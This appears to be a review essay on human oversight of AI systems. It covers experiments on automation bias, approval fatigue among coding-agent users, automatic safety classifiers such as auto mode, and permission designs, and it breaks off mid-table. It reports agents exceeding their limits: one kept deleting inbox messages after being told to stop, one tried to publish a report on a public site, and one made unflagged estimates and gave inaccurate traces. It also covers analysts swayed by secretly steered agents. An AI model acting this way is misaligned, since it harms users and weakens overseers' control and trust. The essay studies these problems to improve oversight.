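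Still, experienced people also give up their first opinions. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in which 50 analysts used an AI agent to help evaluate an imaginary advice programme for farms. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers secretly told the agent to argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no influence.

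Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time if the agent favoured the other option, and 6% of the time if it agreed with them. Both options were reasonable, so switching wasn't a mistake, and the experiment doesn't show a loss of accuracy. But 52% of those who answered a questionnaire at the end thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's, which would give them little reason to go back and check it.

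### Making people think before they accept

The two-step procedure is one form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people stop and think about an answer they would otherwise accept on intuition. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos proposed it to reduce over-reliance on AI. One of their designs made people wait before the AI's answer appeared, another let them choose whether to see it, and a third required them to submit their own answer first.

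These designs reduced over-reliance more than a simple explanation did, but participants liked them less, according to Spillner and colleagues' 2025 paper. Asking people to decide first also led them to report less trust in the AI. Lower trust isn't a drawback if people trusted the system too much, but the dislike is a practical problem because a company that chose a design based on users' preferences could drop the one that prevents the most mistakes.

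Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested a wider range of supports with 108 people, who each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time with one of six kinds of support.

Answering first did little to protect these people, who were about as likely to follow bad advice as good advice. They gave up a right answer 46% of the time when the AI was wrong, and changed a wrong answer to the right one 42% of the time when the AI was right.

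| Support | What it added | Did accuracy clearly improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | The AI's reasons in words | Reports conflict |
| Visual explanation | A picture of what the AI had focused on | Reports conflict |
| Confidence levels | The AI's confidence beside the participant's own | Yes |
| Human feedback | A request for the participant's own view and confidence | No |
| AI-driven questions | Questions that prompted reflection on the AI's answer | No |
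| Performance chart | The AI's and the participant's results so far | Reports conflict |

The reports conflict because Chen and colleagues give two different lists of what improved accuracy, and only confidence levels appear in both. In their summary, they list text explanations, confidence levels and performance charts. In their detailed results, they list visual explanations and confidence levels, and the gain from performance charts was not statistically significant.

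The supports did not clearly increase trust. Average trust ratings fell slightly, but not significantly, with text explanations, visual explanations and confidence levels. But people rated the system as more reliable after using text or visual explanations, so whether an explanation seems to "build trust" can depend on which of two questions on the same form is used to measure it.

This evidence isn't strong enough to rank the six supports. Only 18 people tried each one, and a support that produced a significant gain isn't necessarily better than one whose gain wasn't significant. Having a third try at a question may also help. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reflective questions overloaded people, which is plausible. Their most successful support, a confidence level, hardly counts as forcing, because a person can glance at it and accept the answer anyway.

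Forcing also takes time. In the 2026 experiment, people who decided first took 16.4 minutes on average to complete the study, while the others took 13.8. Spillner and colleagues suggest using the two-step procedure only when the AI's confidence is low. This would annoy reviewers less, but it wouldn't help them catch mistakes that a system makes with high confidence.

### Time, caseload and authority

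The case for giving reviewers more time rests mainly on argument rather than experimental evidence. A caseworker can't use payslips she has no time to read, but the experiments didn't really test this, because their participants usually had nothing further to look up. In the 2025 dropout study, final answers were right 75.1% of the time when they took less than 2 seconds and 66.8% of the time when they took more than 20 seconds. This isn't evidence that rushing improves accuracy, since people presumably spent longer on the harder cases, but it suggests that looking at the same table for longer doesn't help much.

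If reviewers spend more time on each case, they review fewer cases, unless the office gives more time to some cases and less to others. The caseworker's 200 files take 400 minutes at two minutes each. Suppose 40 of them contain an unusually large deposit. She could spend six minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the rest, and still finish in the same time. She would catch more of the late wages and probably miss more of everything else, so the office would need to know which kinds of error are common before adopting this plan.

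A smaller caseload may not keep reviewers alert if errors are rare. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents an economic argument by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as an AI system improves. Suppose a reviewer would need £1 to make the effort of a careful check worthwhile, and she earns a bonus only for each error she finds. If one file in ten contains an error, the bonus must be at least £10, and if one in a hundred does, it must be at least £100. Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation might sensibly delay a better system, accept its occasional failures or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

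Planting known errors among the files is an easier way to give reviewers something to find, and it would show the office how many they catch. But reviewers would spend some of their time on files that don't matter, and they might resent that. This suggestion, too, is inferred from what is known about rare errors and hasn't been tested in the caseworker's office.

Much the same is true of authority to overrule the AI without penalty. Some managers at the Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides, and the caseworker's agreement target discourages her from overriding. But freedom to disagree is clearly not enough. Participants in the Texas, dropout and diabetes experiments could reject the AI's answer without penalty, and they still accepted a lot of wrong advice.

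### Being accountable for the result

Experiments have tested money as one kind of accountability. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments in which people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers picked questions the AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. Across the experiments, people with access to the AI answered correctly 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it.

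In three of the experiments, the researchers rewarded right answers, penalised wrong ones and paid nothing for declining to answer. People became more cautious, but the AI still influenced them. The stakes were small, so a reviewer who could lose her job might react more strongly. She might also, as In-Mind warns, overrule good advice to show that she is doing her job.

What people are accountable for matters a great deal. In Chan's main experiment, participants made loan decisions using an AI system's predictions of default risk. When explanations showed that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This looks like wilful ignorance, because they avoided explanations less when these were purely financial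 or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden.

A reviewer may therefore leave a good explanation unopened if it could give her a reason to do something that costs her money. The caseworker's target gives her a similar reason not to open the payslips. Rewarding correct decisions would remove that conflict, but the office would have to find out which decisions were correct, for instance by having a second caseworker recheck them blind.

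## How do people supervise AI agents in everyday use?

In most of the experiments so far, people judged one answer at a time and the researchers decided how they would check it. People who use AI agents at work largely decide for themselves how to supervise them. They can approve every action, watch and step in, look only at the finished work, or turn off the permission prompts. The best records of what they choose come from software development, where agents first became widely used. As people get used to a coding agent, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt it somewhat more often, but it's doubtful that they get better at catching its mistakes.

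### From approving every action to stepping in

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer until it finishes, it stops to ask something, or the user interrupts it. Each stretch of work is called a *turn*, and a typical turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic says users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

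Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. At the time, Claude Code users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval (*full auto-approval*) in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

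Anthropic thinks these trends reflect a change in how users supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, a shift from "human-in-the-loop" to "human-on-the-loop" oversight.

Growing trust may explain some of the rise in auto-approval, but the study measured users' reliance on the agent, not their trust in it. The default settings also explain some of the rise, because everyone started with the prompts switched on, and a person who never wanted them would have counted as a cautious new user until they found the setting. The most experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked working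 with the agent had probably stopped using it long before then.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that supervision became better targeted. Users who have switched off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have refused at the prompt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were paying less attention. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same data that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more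 often.

The agent also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Most of these questions were about the work, such as which of several approaches the user preferred, and only 11% were requests for approval before taking an action. A user who answers them well helps steer the agent, although Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

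### What developers say they check

Usage records show what people clicked but not how carefully they read. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about this in August and September 2026. Most used several agents, and Claude Code was the most common agent. The researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions they received, many because respondents had rushed through the questions.

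In this survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

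Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave AI agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the risky actions the agents asked them to approve. We would expect the opposite if experienced users were saving their attention for risky actions. The researchers compared how much freedom developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more freedom went with more of these approvals, and there was no sign that developers compensated with other safeguards.

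64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was 61% among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can't replace careful review of actions, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the code before and after a change were more careful about several of the riskiest actions. Wu and colleagues suggest that these comparisons give people something concrete to check.

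Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but a substantial difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These approvals shouldn't all be counted as mistakes, since a developer who has seen the same harmless command a hundred times has little reason to study it again.

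Repeated approval isn't good evidence of trust either. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Salerno and colleagues warn designers that people who repeatedly approve the same request may be tired of being asked.

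Both surveys suggest that many people watch agents as they work. In Salerno's survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect them. But in an earlier study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely monitored agents in real time. The developers focused on setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent and reviewing the results. They gave their agents small tasks, which may have left little to watch, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

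When they reviewed finished work, these developers took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody could inspect everything an agent does. But trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas means that people check its work least where they are least able to spot a mistake.

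### Approving 97% of prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole task. Anthropic suggests that many users approve individual prompts by reflex. People in the field call this *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop paying attention to requests because there are so many.

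The 97% approval rate for commands doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. Users reject plans more often, which is stronger evidence because it shows that they push back when they have something meaningful to judge. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Being willing to reject plans also doesn't mean that users can find their flaws. Participants in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment edited plans freely and still trusted the flawed ones.

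Users' settings give clearer evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were very broad. For instance, allowing every command that begins with "python" lets the agent run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

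Even users who read prompts can find them hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever is inside the script. Fatigue and uninformative prompts probably reinforce each other, since people have little reason to keep reading requests they can't evaluate.

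### The planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how many dangerous commands people would stop. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running anything dangerous.

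Anthropic then gave the same commands to *auto mode*, an automatic check that allows or blocks each of the agent's actions. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. The table shows how the two overlapped. Anthropic gives the totals and how many commands each stopped that the other did not, and the rest follow by subtraction.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
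|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little to the automatic check. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the automatic check alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check did equally well on both, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. The difference is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, not the same people as they tired. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50, and they might have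 missed the command at any point.

It's also unclear how well the 13.6% describes people at work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. Some may have assumed, correctly, that the test environment was safe. But people who know someone is evaluating them might also be more careful than usual. With only one command per person, the study can't show whether a few testers would have caught nearly everything while the rest caught almost nothing. That difference would matter to an organisation deciding whether to replace a few very careful reviewers.

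The 89% needs the same caution because it is only a hit rate, and we also need the automatic check's false alarm rate. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The second sample is small and the check has changed since then, but these 52 actions arose in real work, so they may be a better guide to the check's weaknesses than commands chosen for being clearly dangerous.

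Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using another AI model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if the amount of harm were the same.

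### The change of default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans ran in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. At first, business customers on other plans had to switch it on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

In auto mode, the agent no longer asks the user to approve each command. It can read files and edit those in the project without a check. Most other actions go to a *classifier*, an AI model that checks for irreversible or destructive actions and those aimed outside the user's project. The classifier receives the user's messages and the command but not the agent's explanation, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the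 user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

In an example Anthropic gives from its own offices, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

The effect of the change depends on how users handled the prompts before. Those who bypassed them gain a check. Those who approved them by reflex probably gain too, if the tester study is roughly right. But users who read every request carefully may be worse off, and Anthropic acknowledged in its earlier account that the automatic check is "arguably a regression" for them. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

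Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, and an agent that can run for hours without asking a question is more useful to its customers. It commissioned the tester study, built the check that did better and published the comparison in the announcement of the new default. Even so, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest flaws in the design to explain. An independent study of people working on their own projects might well find that they stop many more commands than the testers did, but they would have to stop over six times as many to match the check.

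The classifier is less reliable when its decision depends on what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier also isn't designed to detect when the agent does the wrong job safely and competently. The developers in Wu's survey would still have to check for this themselves, and it was their main reason for stepping in.

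### Lapses that users don't notice

*Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, examined how well people find these less obvious mistakes. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several had only realised that they weren't checking properly when something went wrong. One said that discovering a made-up article among the AI's citations "snapped me out of it".

The laboratory study then gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read, edit and run it, and question the agent, before handing it in. In two tasks the code was correct. In another two it failed the tests that participants had to run. In the remaining two it passed the tests but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

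Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 (79%) of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

Few of them had neglected to check. The table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
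| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without following all these steps. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the example again, or asking the agent to check its work, wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance wouldn't be zero, but it was hard to think of that test. In five tasks, participants saw evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

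The time people spent was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed it and 5.8 when they missed it, although part of that difference is the time it takes to make a correction. People with more Python skill also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If that holds more widely, the experienced users in Anthropic's data may have learned how to work with an agent without getting better at finding its mistakes.

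A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real effect could be much smaller. Participants also did better in the second half of the session (51%) than in the first (28%), after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They became better at recognising and fixing defects but did not check more often, making extra checks in about 92% of tasks in both halves.

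The overall fix rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose to plant. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in the hardest task. Their misplaced confidence is the more worrying result, because people who believe they have checked enough won't look for help.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that lapses like these are more than bad habits, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to do their own work while supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user starts to approve by habit. Meanwhile, the user gets out of practice and loses track of the project, as Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation*.

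Mitchell and colleagues add that users' fatigue could also affect how agents behave. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. Tired users tend to approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training on their approval would reward agents for producing more of it, making careful review even harder. The researchers describe this loop as a possibility and offer no evidence that it has happened with a particular agent.

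They group their proposals under six headings.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what would change their mind |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about actions that need human judgment, presents related changes together, and leaves routine properties to automatic checks |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation tracks whether reviews are getting shorter, or plants known errors to see who catches them |
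| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the underlying task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long jobs |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise, don't benefit from approving, and have no output targets that discourage scrutiny |

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a whole sequence of actions that the user has to follow as it unfolds. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but argue that a tired user may not read them and that no interface can give an overworked reviewer a break.

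The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than Mitchell and colleagues suggest. The fall from 17% to 5% in the tester study happened within single sessions, so temporary tiredness could explain it. They also rely on studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill. Nobody seems to have followed the same people for months to see whether they get worse at supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger case about what good supervision requires. Programming skill helped people find silent defects and experience with agents didn't, which supports their proposal that users keep practising the work itself.

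Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the same fatigue, arguing that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action because this "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Effective oversight, in its view, depends on whether a person can notice a problem and step in. Automatic checks don't get tired, and a user who doesn't have to answer dozens of routine prompts has more attention left for plans and results.

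The two positions are closer than they look. Mitchell and colleagues also want automatic checks where judgment isn't needed, and neither side defends a long stream of routine prompts. They differ more over what users need once those prompts are removed. Anthropic emphasises tools that let users see what an agent is doing and redirect it easily. Mitchell and colleagues think people also need deliberate interruptions, practice and time, or they will disengage from the work and be unable to help when they are needed.

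Auto mode's fallback shows why they might be right. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, the user has to start approving actions again. Taking over at that point is hard, because the user may not have looked at the session for an hour and the agent is in the middle of something the classifier keeps blocking. A summary of what the agent was trying to do and why the classifier blocked it would help, but the user would still need to understand the project well enough to judge it.

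On present evidence, it makes sense to hand routine approvals to an automatic check, at least where users would otherwise click "yes" to nearly everything. There is much less reason to assume that users will use the attention they save to supervise better, since they could just as easily start a second agent or read something else. One participant interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

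As in the benefits office, planted errors would show an organisation how well its own staff catch mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge people's performance. Staff who expected that might concentrate on spotting the planted errors, which would make the test a worse measure of how well they catch real ones.

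## Which ways of approving and inspecting an agent's actions protect users?

Even if an automatic check handles the routine prompts, designers still have to decide which actions a person should approve and what that person should see. Telling the agent when to ask isn't enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent then began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret, but software around the agent can block an action until the user answers, however the agent interprets its instructions. Several experiments have compared controls of this kind. In them, asking people for permission stopped much less than we might expect, even when the request was in plain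 language.

### A full set of controls

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines most of the controls a user could have over an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. One of its examples is an employee who wants to book tomorrow's shuttle to work.

The agent first writes a plan in ordinary language. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up point, and the agent doesn't start until they accept the plan. A live view of the agent's browser then appears beside its messages. The employee can pause the agent, pick a different seat in that browser and hand control back. The agent can also ask for help, for instance when a website requires proof that the visitor is human.

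Before the agent pays, an *action guard* asks for approval. The developers have labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the guard asks. Scrolling never is, so the guard lets it through. Clicking a button might be, so a separate language model decides whether to ask. Afterwards, the employee can check that the agent booked the right shuttle by looking through its steps and screenshots or asking follow-up questions.

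Some of the protection doesn't depend on the user. The agent works inside an isolated container with its own browser, so it can't use the employee's saved logins. The employee can also restrict it to a list of websites.

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether help from a user improves an agent's results by having a language model play the user on 162 questions that required browsing, files or code. The agent completed 30.3% of them alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each question, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Part of that gain came from tasks where the agent gave no answer and the simulated user supplied one, which happened 18% of the time. A simulated user also doesn't get bored, so the result is weak evidence of whether a person would stop a harmful action.

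Twelve people then used the prototype for an hour and ran three tasks at once. They wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Six thought the agent didn't need to ask before putting something in a shopping basket, and three found it excessive to have to approve changes to the plan that they had requested themselves. Four wanted an option besides yes and no to tell the agent what to do instead. One felt confident leaving several tasks to run because "it looks like a lot of safeguards have been implemented". That may be a fair judgment of the design, but it isn't based on seeing the safeguards stop anything.

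Some evidence suggests that plans prevent trouble more than they help people deal with it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise an agent on live websites under four different arrangements. The agent took fewer problematic actions when the arrangement was built around a plan. But once a problematic action was visible, people with a plan did not show an equally strong advantage in stopping it. No arrangement came out best on all of the participants' ratings. (Editing a plan can also do harm, as it did in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment.)

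### Approving everything, filtering, or setting rules in advance

Yan's experiment on 4 and 5 August 2026 compared three ways of giving an agent permission. It is especially useful because the participants did not work in software and the tasks were everyday ones. Each of the 113 participants, all living in the United States, supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel arrangements and tidying up. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7, such as reading the user's private messages or posting publicly that they were travelling, went beyond what the user had asked for.

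One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a language model had judged each action in advance. It let 8 run and sent the other 10 to the user, including all 7 excess ones. The last group first set a rule of "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

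| | Approve every action | Automatic filter, then ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who had written their own rules were the least protected. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer excess actions than people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than people with the filter, but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. People with rules saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, but they didn't reliably save time. In all three groups, nearly all required actions went ahead.

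Yan had trouble filling the groups evenly. The study first assigned people at random, but later recruits all went into the group that wrote rules and made up 19 of its 35 members. Among the people assigned at random, the gap between writing rules and approving everything was 25 points. The late recruits therefore don't seem to have produced the result, though this comparison includes only 16 people who wrote rules, and the true gap could be from 10 to 40 points.

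Afterwards, participants rated how much control they felt they had. These ratings were high in all three groups and did not differ reliably between them. Ratings of effort, understanding, uncertainty and willingness to use the system did not differ reliably either. Participants gave these ratings before they saw a list of what the assistant had done. They were presumably rating how it felt to make the decisions, and writing rules and answering prompts involves many decisions.

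### How "ask me first" turned into "yes"

The rules failed mainly because people avoided making them firm. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". The table shows what happened to the 245 excess actions in this group, 7 for each of 35 people.

| The user's rule | Excess actions covered | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask me first | 199 | 133 | 66 |
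| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Users had looked at a description of the action and approved it in nine out of ten cases where an excess action went ahead. People who had written rules approved 67% of the excess actions they were asked about, compared with 46% for the filter group and 40% for people who were asked to approve every action.

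Some of that difference could arise because people who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, which removes some likely refusals from the count. But even if we count all 31 automatic blocks as refusals, the approval rate is 58%, still well above the other two groups' rates. Perhaps people who had already set rules felt that any request reaching them had passed some check. Yan didn't ask for their reasons, so this is a guess.

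Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. The pattern remains without that action, with approval rates of 61% for people with rules, 40% for people with the filter and 32% for people asked to approve every action. People also approved some intrusive requests. Of the 23 people with an "ask" rule for private information, 17 let the assistant read their private messages.

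Shortly before the simulated day began, everyone had answered questions about similar cases, and some of these approvals contradicted their answers. Among the excess actions that an "ask" rule sent to the user, 56 matched a case where that person had answered "never", and people approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable because the categories were so broad. A rule against spending any money would have blocked the airport ride as well as the $25 lounge pass. Private information was the exception. Both of the simulation's actions in that category were excessive, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, but participants couldn't have known that when they wrote their rules. Yan suggests narrower rules that the system proposes after watching what a user approves, such as always allowing messages to one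 particular person. Nobody has tested whether people would commit to those more readily.

The filter group's results also point to a weakness in asking people for approval. The language model flagged all 7 excess actions, so a person had approved every excess action that went ahead in this group. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all 7, but it would also have stopped 3 required actions: booking the ride, binning an advertisement and deleting a duplicate file. The model judged a single script of 18 actions once, so it might do much worse elsewhere.

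Real users might be stricter, since participants had no money or privacy at stake and the session took about 11 minutes. But more than a third of the actions were excessive, far more than a user of a decent agent would see, and participants had little time to tire of answering. Everyday users who see a bad request once a week could easily be less alert, as the high approval rates among Claude Code users suggest.

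A product built on such rules would also need software to decide which rule covers each action, and that software can make mistakes. Yan built a classifier for this and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The classifier let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

### Inspecting what the agent has done

Many users would rather let an agent finish and check its work afterwards. To do so, they rely on the *action trace*, the record an agent shows of its plan, steps and reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft of how well people find errors with these records, each with 12 people already somewhat familiar with agents.

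The first study used Magentic-UI's ordinary trace, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. Participants used the agent to order a pizza, collect a website's tuna recipes and work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Together, the person and agent got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items added to the basket when it held only two, and the participant believed the trace.

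Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's process, a paragraph of text with links to screenshots, and a *specification*, which listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations may be more informative. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent had gone about the task sensibly, including one who wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

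For the last study, the researchers built a display based on the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant place in the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
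|---|---|---|
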